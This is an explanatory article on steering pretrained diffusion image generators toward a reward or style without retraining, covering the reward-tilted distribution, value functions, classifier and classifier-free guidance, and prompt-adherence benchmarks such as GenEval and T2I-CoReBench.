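# Reward alignment of pretrained image generators: steering a base model toward a style or task without retraining

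## What reward alignment means for an image generator

Reward alignment means shifting an image generator's output toward images that score well on a chosen measure, the reward, while keeping the output close to what the generator would normally make. The generator is a neural network already trained on a very large collection of pictures, usually with captions, and its images resemble that collection. Users often want something narrower, such as flat colours and heavy outlines, exactly four cups on the table, or the sort of picture people prefer. *Diamond Maps* (Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two broad families of methods. Fine-tuning trains the generator further until it normally produces high-reward images. Inference-time methods leave the pretrained generator (the base model) unchanged and intervene while it produces each image. How they can intervene depends on how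 the base model turns noise into a picture.

### From noise to an image

Most of the methods work on diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Training a diffusion model starts by ruining pictures. Take a clean image x_0 and a field of random Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mix them:

x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t ε

The time t runs from 0 to T. As t rises, a_t falls from 1 toward 0 and b_t grows, so x_T is effectively pure noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used this formula to reach any noise level in one step, which made training efficient. Training picks a random image, t and ε, and penalizes the squared error in the network's prediction of ε from x_t.

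Subtracting the predicted noise from a noisy image x_t and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean image x_0. Many clean images could lie behind the same noisy one, and the single prediction that minimizes the expected squared error is their average. The denoiser D outputs this average, D(x_t) = E[x_0 | x_t]. This explains why, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, even a perfect denoiser gives blurry predictions at high noise levels.

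The denoiser has a twin called the score, written ∇ log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the distribution of noisy images at time t. The score is the direction in which a small change to the noisy image would raise its log-probability fastest. Tweedie's formula ties the two together:

a_t D(x_t) = x_t + b_t² ∇ log p_t(x_t)

If a network predicts the noise, the clean image or the score, the other two follow by arithmetic. Steering methods often use this, because correcting the score also corrects the predicted image.

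To generate an image, the sampler draws x_T at random and works backward. At each step the network estimates the clean image, and the sampler moves part of the way toward that estimate, then adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. Early steps fix the overall layout and later ones fill in detail, as Lai and colleagues describe, so an intervention meant to change the composition has to come early. Current models need far fewer steps. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes images from a further-trained version that takes only 4 steps as visually comparable to images from 40 steps.

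Flow models replace the noising schedule with a straight line between the clean image and noise. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) gives the usual form as x_σ = (1 − σ) x_0 + σ ε, where σ = 0 is the clean image and σ = 1 is pure noise. The network predicts the velocity ε − x_0, and subtracting σ times this prediction from x_σ gives the denoiser's estimate of the clean image. According to *LEAP* (2026), leading text-to-image models increasingly use this formulation, although people still call them diffusion models.

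A trained model can generate images in two ways. One follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE) and adds fresh noise at every step. The other follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE) and adds no noise after the start. Lai and colleagues show that the two produce the same distribution of images at every noise level. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) notes that all the randomness under the ODE is in the starting noise, so a half-finished image can end only one way, whereas under the SDE it can end in many. A method that copies a promising half-finished image to get varied results therefore needs the SDE or another source of noise, while a method that searches over starting noise is better off with the ODE.

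A text-to-image model also has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into a list of vectors that the denoising network takes as an extra input at every step. The denoising usually happens in a compressed space. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, argued that most of the information in a digital image is detail people can't perceive, and that diffusion models waste computation on it. They first trained an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller array, called the latent, and a decoder that turns the latent back into an image. They then ran diffusion on the latents. Qwen-Image-2.0 still uses this design. Its encoder shrinks each side of the image 16-fold and keeps 64 numbers per position, which reduces a 1,024-by-1,024 picture from about 3.1 million numbers to about 262,000. Some newer generators, covered in *Pixel-Space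 Diffusion Transformers* (2026), work on pixels directly. In a latent model, x_t is a noisy latent, so a reward based on the picture can only be computed after decoding.

### The reward-tilted distribution

A reward is a function r(x) that gives each finished image x a number, and it may also take the prompt into account. It can be a formula, a program that counts objects, or a reward model, which is a network trained, usually on human choices between images, to predict such a number.

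Simply maximizing r is a bad goal. As *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) puts it, generation would collapse onto the maximizers and throw away what the pretrained model knows. The usual remedy charges a price for leaving the base model. Among all distributions p over images, look for the one that maximizes

E[r(x)] − α KL(p ‖ p_base)

The first term is the average reward of images drawn from p. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p(x)/p_base(x)) over images drawn from p. The divergence is zero when p equals p_base and grows as p puts more weight on images that the base model rarely makes. The temperature α sets how much the divergence counts relative to the reward.

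This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Let Z be the average of exp(r(x)/α) over the base model's images, and define

p_tilt(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)/α) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(x) = α log(p_tilt(x)/p_base(x)) + α log Z. Put this into the goal, and the p_base terms cancel:

E[r(x)] − α KL(p ‖ p_base) = α log Z − α KL(p ‖ p_tilt)

The first term on the right does not depend on p. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when p = p_tilt. So the best distribution is p_tilt, the reward-tilted distribution, which reweights each image under the base model by exp(r(x)/α). Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, treat it as the common target of nearly all inference-time methods, which they say differ in how they approximate it. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*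 (2026) writes λ for 1/α, and Holderrieth and colleagues absorb the temperature α into r.

Suppose a user prompts the base model for a harbour in the style of a woodblock print, and 90% of the images it generates are photographs, 9% are paintings and 1% are woodblock prints. The reward for style is 0 for a photograph, 1 for a painting and 3 for a woodblock print.

| Kind of image | Base probability | Reward | Multiplier at α = 1 | Tilted, α = 1 | Multiplier at α = 0.5 | Tilted, α = 0.5 |
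|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Painting | 0.09 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.18 | 7.4 | 0.12 |
| Woodblock print | 0.01 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.15 | 403 | 0.72 |

At α = 1, woodblock prints become fifteen times as common, but photographs are still the most common. Halving the temperature to α = 0.5 squares every multiplier, which makes prints the most common. The average reward rises from 0.12 under the base model to 0.63 at α = 1 and 2.28 at α = 0.5, while the divergence rises from 0 to 0.33 and then 2.84. The share of paintings doubles at α = 1 but falls back at α = 0.5, because the multiplier for prints has grown more than the one for paintings. Stronger steering can therefore make an image less common even when its reward is above the base model's average.

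A fourth kind of image, with a reward of 10 and a base probability of zero, would have a tilted probability of zero at any temperature, because zero times exp(10/α) is zero. Tilting reweights the images the base model can already make and cannot add new ones. Exact zeros are rare in the space where diffusion happens, because Gaussian noise gives every region some probability. (They do exist in pixel space for a latent model, because no latent decodes to certain pictures.) But very small probabilities are still hard to overcome. An image type with a base probability of one in a trillion needs r/α to exceed the rest by nearly 28 before it becomes as common as everything else together, and a search that draws candidates from the base model will almost never find it. When the wanted style is this rare or absent in the base model, new information has to come from training or a different input.

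The formula also covers tasks that people do not usually call alignment. Uehara and colleagues show that if α = 1 and r(x) is the log-probability a classifier assigns to the label "woodblock print", then by Bayes' rule the tilted distribution is the base model's distribution conditioned on that label. Filling in a missing part of a photograph is another such task, with a reward for images that match the surviving part.

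### Scoring a half-finished image

The tilted distribution describes finished images, but the sampler has to make its decisions at x_T, at x_t and so on down, long before there is anything to score. What it needs is a score for a half-finished image that reflects what the image could still become. The value function supplies one:

v_t(x_t) = α log E[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t]

The average is over all the clean images that the base model could generate from x_t. At t = 0 the image is already clean, so v_0 equals r.

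Write s for t − 1, the next and slightly cleaner time. The base model moves from x_t to x_s with probability p_base(x_s | x_t). The optimal steered step is

p_base(x_s | x_t) · exp(v_s(x_s)/α) / exp(v_t(x_t)/α)

The denominator makes the probabilities sum to one, because averaging exp(v_s/α) over the base model's possible next steps gives exactly exp(v_t/α). Multiplying the steps along a whole path from x_T to x_0 cancels the factor exp(v/α) for each intermediate image, since it appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. This leaves the path's base probability times exp(r(x_0)/α)/exp(v_T(x_T)/α). Reweighting the choice of starting noise by exp(v_T(x_T)/α)/Z cancels the remaining denominator, so every path has its base probability times exp(r(x_0)/α)/Z. Summing over all the paths that end in the same image gives p_tilt. Uehara and colleagues state this as their central theorem.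 In practice, samplers often skip the reweighting of the starting noise, which makes little difference under SDE sampling because x_T carries almost no information about the final image.

The harbour example shows the cancellation if we add a single halfway stage with two possible forms. The base model reaches a soft blur 90% of the time, which ends as a photograph in 98% of cases and a painting in 2%. It reaches a blur with flat patches of colour 10% of the time, which ends as a photograph (18%), a painting (72%) or a woodblock print (10%). These figures reproduce the base probabilities in the table. At α = 1, the soft blur has a value of 0.03 and the flat one 1.42. Reweighting the first step raises the chance of the flat blur from 0.10 to 0.31, and reweighting the second raises the chance that the flat blur becomes a print from 0.10 to 0.48. The product is 0.15, which matches the table.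 The flat blur's value is higher than its average reward of 1.02 because the exponential gives extra weight to the rare high-reward ending, and more so at low temperature.

In continuous time, the reweighting adds a term to the score, so the score of the tilted distribution at time t is the base score plus ∇v_t(x_t)/α. This is why so many methods add a gradient to each denoising step. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* and Holderrieth and colleagues both start from this form.

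Knowing v would nearly solve the problem, but it is unavailable because computing it requires averaging over all the possible endings of x_t, and seeing even one ending means running the rest of the denoising process. If a 40-step sampler tested each intermediate image with 50 trial completions, it would need 39,000 extra denoising steps for one picture, before comparing any alternatives.

Fifty completions may be far too few. In the harbour example at α = 0.5, the true average of exp(r/α) from the start is 5.6. About three in five batches of fifty contain no woodblock print at all, and those give an estimate near 1.6; a batch with exactly one print gives about 9.6. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) identifies the same problem in estimates of the value's gradient, which are biased at any finite sample size and can be very noisy because high-reward samples are rare. The estimate is therefore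 least reliable when the base model rarely produces high-reward images, which is also when steering has to change its output most. Many methods avoid the completions and apply the reward to the denoiser's average image, r(D(x_t)), which takes little compute but introduces other errors.

Uehara and colleagues identify a second obstacle, which is that even with a good estimate of v, sampling from the reweighted step requires normalizing over every possible next image. There are too many to enumerate, so some methods push the step along a gradient instead. Others draw a few candidates and keep or drop them according to their estimated value.

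### Weights, sampling and inputs

A developer who wants higher reward can change three things. The first is the weights. Before releasing Qwen-Image-2.0, the Qwen team used reinforcement learning to raise its scores from separate reward models for aesthetics, agreement with the prompt, portraits and editing. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) connects this kind of training to steering, since the correction that a steering method applies while generating one image can also serve as a training target and become permanent. Value functions can also be used for both steering and training, as *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes. Anyone who steers a released model usually tilts a distribution that its makers have already tuned toward their own idea of a good picture.

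Reward alignment can also change the sampling procedure while keeping the weights frozen. Some methods add reward gradients to the denoising steps. Others generate several images in parallel and drop the low-scoring ones midway. Best-of-N generates N finished images and keeps the one with the highest score.

The third is the inputs, which for these models are the prompt and the starting noise. Qwen-Image-2.0 comes with a prompt enhancer, a separate language model that expands a short request into a detailed one. The team trained it partly by feeding its rewrites to a frozen image generator and rewarding those that led to better pictures. The generator's weights stay fixed, but a new prompt replaces p_base(x | prompt) with a different distribution. Unlike tilting, this can turn an image that was extremely rare under the old wording into a common one.

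*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* is a borderline case. It trains a small add-on to the text encoder so that a plain prompt has the effect of a rewritten one. The denoising network never changes, but this is still fine-tuning because it requires training and storing new weights.

Which of these methods to use depends a good deal on whether the reward is differentiable. If it is, a computer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the score and pass that information back through the decoder to the half-finished image. A reward model that is a neural network normally allows this. A program that counts cups and returns a whole number does not, and neither does a person's choice between two pictures, so those rewards require methods that only compare scores.

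The choice of method depends partly on how much computation is allowed per image. Best-of-N needs no gradients and hardly any code, but in the harbour example it has to generate a hundred images on average to find one print. Some methods do part of the computation in advance. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) runs the base model many times and fits an estimate of the value function to the results. It separates this one-time computation from the smaller amount needed for each later image.

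The choice between fine-tuning and inference-time steering depends partly on how often the goal changes. Holderrieth and colleagues point out that developers must repeat fine-tuning for every new reward, while steering often makes sampling much slower and relies on inaccurate approximations. *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (2026) emphasizes that a steering method can use a different reward for the next image without further training. If fine-tuning takes as much compute as generating 90,000 ordinary images, and steering takes ten times the usual compute per image, then fine-tuning uses less compute overall when a developer generates more than 10,000 images for the same goal.

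## Why a good base model can still miss the prompt or the style

In the harbour example, the user wanted a woodblock print, but the base model returned a photograph nine times out of ten. Those photographs could all have had high image quality, meaning they were sharp, well lit and free of bent masts. Image quality is separate from prompt adherence, which is whether the image contains what the prompt describes. Fit to taste is whether a particular user likes the picture, and two users who typed the same prompt may disagree about that.

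Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, kept these standards apart when they evaluated OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023. Raters saw two images side by side and chose the one that better matched the caption, the one they would prefer to see, or the one with more coherent objects. For the last two questions they did not see the caption. On the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into ratings, the rival generator Midjourney 5.2 was 22 points behind DALL-E 3 on coherence and 43 behind on preference, but 258 behind on matching the caption. (GPT-4 had expanded the captions, which suited DALL-E 3.)

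Current models still often miss part of a difficult prompt. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests them on 801 deliberately hard prompts with checkable constraints, such as a compass whose needle points toward the setting sun. Google's Nano Banana Pro met every constraint on 23.9% of the prompts that could be scored, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 on 6.0%. Yet the two have nearly equal scores, 1100 and 1105 respectively, on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of images. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that draws by writing code for a web page, met every constraint 40.5% of the time, but its pictures got a lower aesthetic score than those of either company's best image model.

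These cases are exceptions. Hu and colleagues found that models with higher scores on their benchmark usually do better in popular votes too. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators ranked GPT Image 2 first on quality, aesthetics and prompt alignment. A base model that is better in one respect tends to be better in the others, so the distinction matters most when a method deliberately raises one score.

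### How GenEval checks a picture

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) replaces the rater with a program. Its 553 prompts come from templates such as "a photo of a [color] [object]" and cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting from two to four, colors, relative position, and attribute binding (giving two objects different colors).

An object detector first finds and outlines the objects in the image. For counting, the program compares the number of detections with the number in the prompt. For position, it compares the centres of the two bounding boxes. For color, it crops each object, paints the background grey and uses CLIP, an OpenAI network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, to pick the best-fitting color. An image passes only if it meets every requirement in the prompt. The program averages the results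 over four images per prompt and then over the six tasks. On a test set of 1,200 images, its verdicts matched those of human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

The first four rows below are Ghosh and colleagues' results from 2023, and the last two come from *Mage-Flow* (2026).

| Model | Counting | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
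| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| IF-XL | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Even in 2023, all four models drew a single object correctly at least 97% of the time. They failed when the prompt specified the number of objects, their positions, or which color went with which object.

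### Where the failures come from

Part of the explanation is the training objective, which penalizes errors in predicting noise but doesn't check whether a finished picture has the four cups the prompt asked for. Ignoring the word "four" probably adds little to the training error, because at all but the highest noise levels the noisy image already shows how many cups there are. More training of the same kind does not fix this. Ghosh and colleagues tested five successive versions of Stable Diffusion 1, each trained for longer than the last, which scored 0.41, 0.44, 0.43, 0.42 and 0.43.

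Training captions are another cause. Betker and colleagues note that people who caption images online tend to name the main subject and leave out details such as the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of objects, their colors and sizes, and any text in the picture. A network can't learn what "to the left of" looks like from captions that never mention it. Some captions have almost nothing to do with the image, such as "is he finished...just about!" for a photograph of a quilt.

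To test whether better captions would help, Betker and colleagues built a captioning model and fine-tuned one version to write short captions about the main subject and another to write long captions that also covered the background, style, coloring and visible text. They then trained three identical diffusion models on the same images, one with only the original captions, one with 95% short synthetic captions, and one with 95% long synthetic captions. Each model trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 2,048 images, about a billion images in all, and then generated 50,000 pictures for scoring with CLIP.

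The gain from synthetic captions was slight on prompts taken from the original captions, about 27.1 against 26.8, but much larger on long, detailed prompts. In a further comparison, a mixture with 95% synthetic captions beat those with 90% and 80%, and the researchers dropped a 65% mixture partway through because it was far behind. They used the 95% mixture for DALL-E 3.

The experiment isolates the effect of captions well, since nothing else differed between the models. But a higher CLIP score is poor evidence that a model counts better, because Ghosh and colleagues found CLIP similarity much worse than a detector at judging counts. The finished DALL-E 3 did far better than its rivals on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts. It got 70.4% of images correct, against 46.9% for Stable Diffusion XL, but it also had other improvements that the researchers did not test separately.

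Training on long captions made DALL-E 3 work better with long prompts. Its DrawBench score rose to 81.0% when GPT-4 expanded the prompts first. The captioner was also unreliable at describing where objects were, which made DALL-E 3 unreliable at placing them.

The text encoder can also fail to match adjectives to the right nouns. Stable Diffusion 2.1 often swapped the colors of two objects, though it did better on attribute binding than version 1.5. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that its larger text encoder, trained on different data, may be the reason. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) gives cleaner evidence because it changed only the text conditioning of Alibaba's Qwen-Image. This raised the model's score for composing complex scenes from 78.5 to 84.8, while a matched natural-language baseline reached 80.8. The encoder is not the only factor, since the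 three sizes of the IF model share one text encoder and attribute binding still rose from 0.14 in the smallest to 0.35 in the largest.

Some combinations are also rare in the data. Ghosh and colleagues used CLIP to search LAION-5B, a set of several billion captioned web images, for real pictures matching their prompts. The search scored 0.89 on single objects, 0.22 on pairs and 0.00 on attribute binding. CLIP may have missed some matching pictures, but pictures of blue cows, for example, are rare on the web. Every Stable Diffusion and IF model they tested beat the search on attribute binding, so generators can combine things they have seldom or never seen together, though not reliably.

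Style words fail for a different reason. "Watercolor" covers many looks, and a model that has learned its training data perfectly will produce each look about as often as it appeared under that word. Suppose 5% of the watercolors in the data had dark outlines and dense color. A user who wants that look will find none in 81% of batches of four, even though every image is a watercolor. Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect, usually narrows the range of looks further. There is little measured evidence on style because benchmark designers prefer things they can check. Hu and colleagues left style out of their prompts because they considered it too subjective, and GenEval's detector is less accurate on clip art than on photographs.

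### GenEval 2 and T2I-CoReBench

As generators improved, GenEval became less accurate. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgments of images from eight models. GenEval's score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was within 3 points of the human score. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana), GenEval's score was 75.4% and the human score was 93.1%. GenEval's object detector was trained on ordinary photographs, and its position rule tends to reject a correct image of a suitcase under a table because the bounding boxes of the two objects overlap. With expanded prompts, people accepted 96.7% of the Gemini model's images, which left the test almost no room to measure further improvement.

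*EPIC* (2026) also found evidence of scoring errors in GenEval. Of 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong, GPT-5.5 judged 190 to be right. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) no longer treats GenEval as primary evidence of quality. Papers often report gains of 2 or 3 points on the benchmark, but with errors this large, such gains mean little for recent models.

Kamath and colleagues' replacement has 800 prompts, each with 3 to 10 "atoms", which are objects, attributes (including counts) or relations. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five atoms. The prompts include objects the old detector could not recognize, counts up to seven, and relations such as "chasing". Human annotators checked each atom separately. The best model, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, got 85.3% of atoms right, but it got every atom right in only 35.8% of prompts.

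Those two figures can be partly reconciled. If every atom independently had an 85% chance of being right, a model would get about 37% of these prompts fully right. But the same calculation gives 20% for prompts with ten atoms, and the four recent models averaged close to zero on those, so errors become more frequent as the number of atoms grows. Counting, spatial relations and verbs caused the most errors.

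The benchmark scores images automatically with Soft-TIFA, which queries a vision-language model with one question per atom and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct answers. A single failure lowers this score more than it would lower an ordinary average. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.52 and the ordinary average is 0.70. Soft-TIFA ranks models much as people do but gives higher scores. On the original prompts, it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6, while people accepted 31.0% of the images.

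Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Easier Painting Than Thinking*, built T2I-CoReBench because earlier tests used sparse scenes and, at most, simple one-step inferences. It has 1,080 prompts and about 13,500 yes-or-no questions, which Gemini 2.5 Flash answers by looking at the image. Composition prompts spell out everything, with up to about 25 objects. Reasoning prompts leave something to infer, such as juice bursting from a tomato squeezed in a fist. The score is the share of questions passed, so an image can earn 90 and still contain mistakes. These results are from early 2026:

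| Model | Composition | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 41.5 | 35.9 | 37.8 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 83.7 | 51.7 | 62.4 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 84.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 88.3 | 71.3 | 77.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 85.5 | 74.6 | 78.2 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 89.7 | 82.7 | 85.0 |

Leading models now rarely fail on single objects, simple colors, pairs of objects and short pieces of text. Text-rendering scores rose from 15.6 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to 98.1 for Nano Banana Pro. Good models still handle small counts better than weaker ones. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), FLUX.2 scored 93.2 out of 100 when asked for a kitchen with exactly four chairs and two stools, while Hunyuan 3.0 scored only 3.6. Large exact quantities, unusual spatial arrangements and physical consistency remain hard for every image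 model. On GenOlympiad's prompts of these kinds, Nano Banana Pro fully succeeded 11% to 17% of the time.

### Unlikely images and unlearned concepts

Steering can help when the base model is able to produce the right image but seldom does. A benchmark that draws one image per prompt can't identify these cases. A score of 36% could mean that every prompt succeeds about a third of the time, or that about a third of prompts always succeed and the rest never do. Distinguishing the two requires several images per prompt. If each image has a 5% chance of success, a batch of fifty will contain at least one good image 92% of the time. If each has a one in 10,000 chance, a batch of fifty will contain one only 0.5% of the time.

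Swapped colors, small miscounts and failures to produce a style's less common looks are mostly of this kind. *RAISE* (2026), for instance, reached 0.94 on GenEval without further training.

In other cases, the model can draw the required image but does not infer from the prompt what it should contain. One GenOlympiad category includes prompts for images such as 23 dice that add up to 131. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score in that category rose from 6.5 to 55.8. On spatial prompts, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, so describing the arrangement more clearly did not help the model draw it.

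Steering is least useful when the model never learned the concept. DALL-E 3 could not reliably draw *Arum dioscoridis*, a flowering plant, because its captioner tended to invent species names or leave them out. If the model can draw a flower of that shape from a different description, a better prompt or a reward that recognizes the plant may still produce it. If it can't, the information has to come from training or a reference image.

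Li and colleagues found that a model kept drawing round car wheels even when the rewritten prompt explicitly asked for square ones. They attribute this to the strong association the model has learned between wheels and roundness. Steering could work only if the model sometimes draws a square wheel, and their test doesn't show whether it does.

Steering also needs a reward that can detect the mistake. On GenOlympiad's hard questions, a vision-language model's judgments from the image alone matched human judgments 68.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the evaluation first drew boxes and guide lines on the image and checked their placement.

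## From 2021: guidance scale and prompt wording

The probability that an image classifier assigns to a label such as "corgi" can serve as a reward for steering. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) showed that this works on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their method, classifier guidance, led within a year to the guidance scale that users of image generators still adjust.

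### Guidance from a classifier

For a noisy image x_t and a label y, Bayes' rule gives

p(x_t | y) = p(x_t) p(y | x_t) / p(y)

Take logarithms, then the gradient with respect to x_t. The term p(y) does not depend on x_t, so it vanishes:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The base model already supplies the first term on the right, its own score. The second term comes from the classifier and gives the small change to the pixels that would raise the label's log-probability fastest. Adding it at every denoising step makes a general image model draw corgis.

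The classifier's input is x_t, which is almost pure noise in the early steps. A classifier trained only on clean photographs is unreliable there, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained theirs on images with the same noise that the diffusion model uses. Because the noisy images keep their original labels, the classifier learns the average of p(y | x_0) over the clean images that could have produced x_t. That average is exp(v_t), where v_t is the value function for the reward log p(y | x_0) at α = 1. Classifier guidance therefore learns the value function in advance and needs no trial completions.

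By Bayes' rule, the classifier gradient should have a scale of 1. When Dhariwal and Nichol used that scale with a model trained without labels, the classifier gave the target class, corgi, a probability of around 50%, but the pictures did not look like corgis. Raising the scale to 10 increased the probability to nearly 100% and produced recognizable corgis. In principle, a scale of s multiplies the base distribution by p(y | x)^s, up to normalization, which is the same as lowering the classifier's temperature to 1/s.

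Their results on 256-by-256 ImageNet images show the downside. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones.

| Base model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | None | 26.2 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
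| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.0 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | None | 10.9 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

### Guidance without a classifier

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, which, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) points out, rules out complex descriptions. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got rid of it by using Bayes' rule in the other direction. Since p(y | x_t) is proportional to p(x_t | y)/p(x_t),

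∇ log p(y | x_t) = ∇ log p(x_t | y) − ∇ log p(x_t)

Both terms on the right are scores that a diffusion model can supply, one with the prompt and one without. Multiplying this difference by a guidance scale w and adding it to the unconditional score gives classifier-free guidance. The same rule works for scores, noise predictions and clean-image estimates:

prediction = unconditional + w (conditional − unconditional)

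At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, w = 1 is ordinary prompting, and anything higher exaggerates the prompt. (Ho and Salimans' own w is smaller by 1; the figures below use the scale defined here.)

For example, one pixel might have a noisy red value of 0.5 at a noise level where a_t = 0.6 and b_t = 0.8. Clean values range from −1 to 1. With an empty prompt, the network predicts noise of 0.40, which implies a clean value of (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.40)/0.6 = 0.30. With the prompt "a red barn", it predicts noise of 0.25, which implies a clean value of 0.50. At w = 3, the guided noise is 0.40 + 3 × (0.25 − 0.40) = −0.05, and the guided clean value is 0.90. If the next noise level has a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, an ODE sampler sets the pixel to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.6 × (−0.05) = 0.69, compared with 0.55 at w = 1. At w = 7.5, the guided clean value would be 1.80, which is above the maximum of 1.

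One network makes both predictions. During training, developers replace the caption with an empty string for a random share of the examples, so the network also learns to denoise without a prompt. Ho and Salimans found that shares of 10% and 20% worked about equally well, and that 50% was worse. The main drawback is that every sampling step needs two runs of the network, but according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the images are significantly better than with classifier guidance.

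### Adherence, diversity and color

Much of a model's apparent ability to follow prompts comes from guidance. *Revisiting Classifier-Free Guidance Methods in Latent Diffusion Models* (Sergievskii, Turevich and Kastryulin, 2026) compares two models with and without it. Guidance raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.367 to 0.655 and that of FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base from 0.346 to 0.786. It also raised FLUX.2's score for rendering text from 0.177 to 0.736.

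Raising the guidance scale (w) above the usual settings adds little. In *Guidance Matters* (2026), Stable Diffusion XL scored 55.8% on GenEval at w = 5.5, 59.6% at about 14 and 56.5% at about 16.

Diversity falls as the guidance scale w rises. On 128-by-128 ImageNet images, Ho and Salimans got an FID of 7.27 at w = 1, their best FID of 2.43 at w = 1.3, and 21.53 at w = 5. The Inception Score rose from 82 at w = 1 to 421 at w = 5. This score is higher when a classifier recognizes images confidently, but it doesn't measure variety within a class.

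Ho and Salimans also noticed saturated colors at w = 4. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) explains the saturation using autoguidance, a variant that replaces the unconditional prediction with a weaker model's. At each position in the image, the correction has a part parallel to the clean estimate and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part only stretches the estimate, which intensifies the color, yet it was 50–60% of the correction's size. Removing it raised the highest usable scale from about 2 to between 2.5 and 3. Sadat and colleagues' adaptive projected guidance (APG, 2025) applies the same idea to classifier-free guidance.

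*Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator* (2026) attributes some of the saturation to the size of the sampler's steps and changes one coefficient to compensate, which adds no computation. This improved FID in all nine settings tested on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, though ordinary guidance sometimes scored better on another quality measure.

These repairs are hard to compare because popular reward models give higher scores to images with the fault being repaired. *Guidance Matters* generated "an astronaut riding a horse" at guidance scales from 5.5 to 20. The score from HPS v2, a reward model trained on human choices, rose steadily from 31.5 to 32.6 even as the picture began to degrade. To correct for this, the paper measured how far each rival method pushes in the same direction as ordinary guidance, then compared the method with ordinary guidance at that strength. On one large prompt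 set, CFG++ won 61% of comparisons against the default scale but only 53% against the matched one. Z-Sampling's win rate fell from 70% to 62%. APG won just 41% both times, perhaps because it removes the saturation that raises scores from these reward models.

Sergievskii and colleagues tested eight alternatives to classifier-free guidance on prompt-following benchmarks, without using preference scores. Self-attention guidance raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 0.655 to 0.715 on GenEval, but on FLUX.2 no alternative beat classifier-free guidance by more than the margin of error on any main score. They tried only one hand-picked setting per method, so better tuning might change the ranking, but classifier-free guidance remains a sensible default five years on.

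### Why guidance misses its own target

The derivation suggests that guided images follow p(x) p(y | x)^w, the base distribution tilted toward the prompt at temperature 1/w. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, proved that they do not. The tilted distribution describes clean images, so a correct sampler must tilt first and then add noise to find the score it needs at time t. Guidance tilts the already noisy distribution instead, and the order matters. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) writes out both versions, up to a constant:

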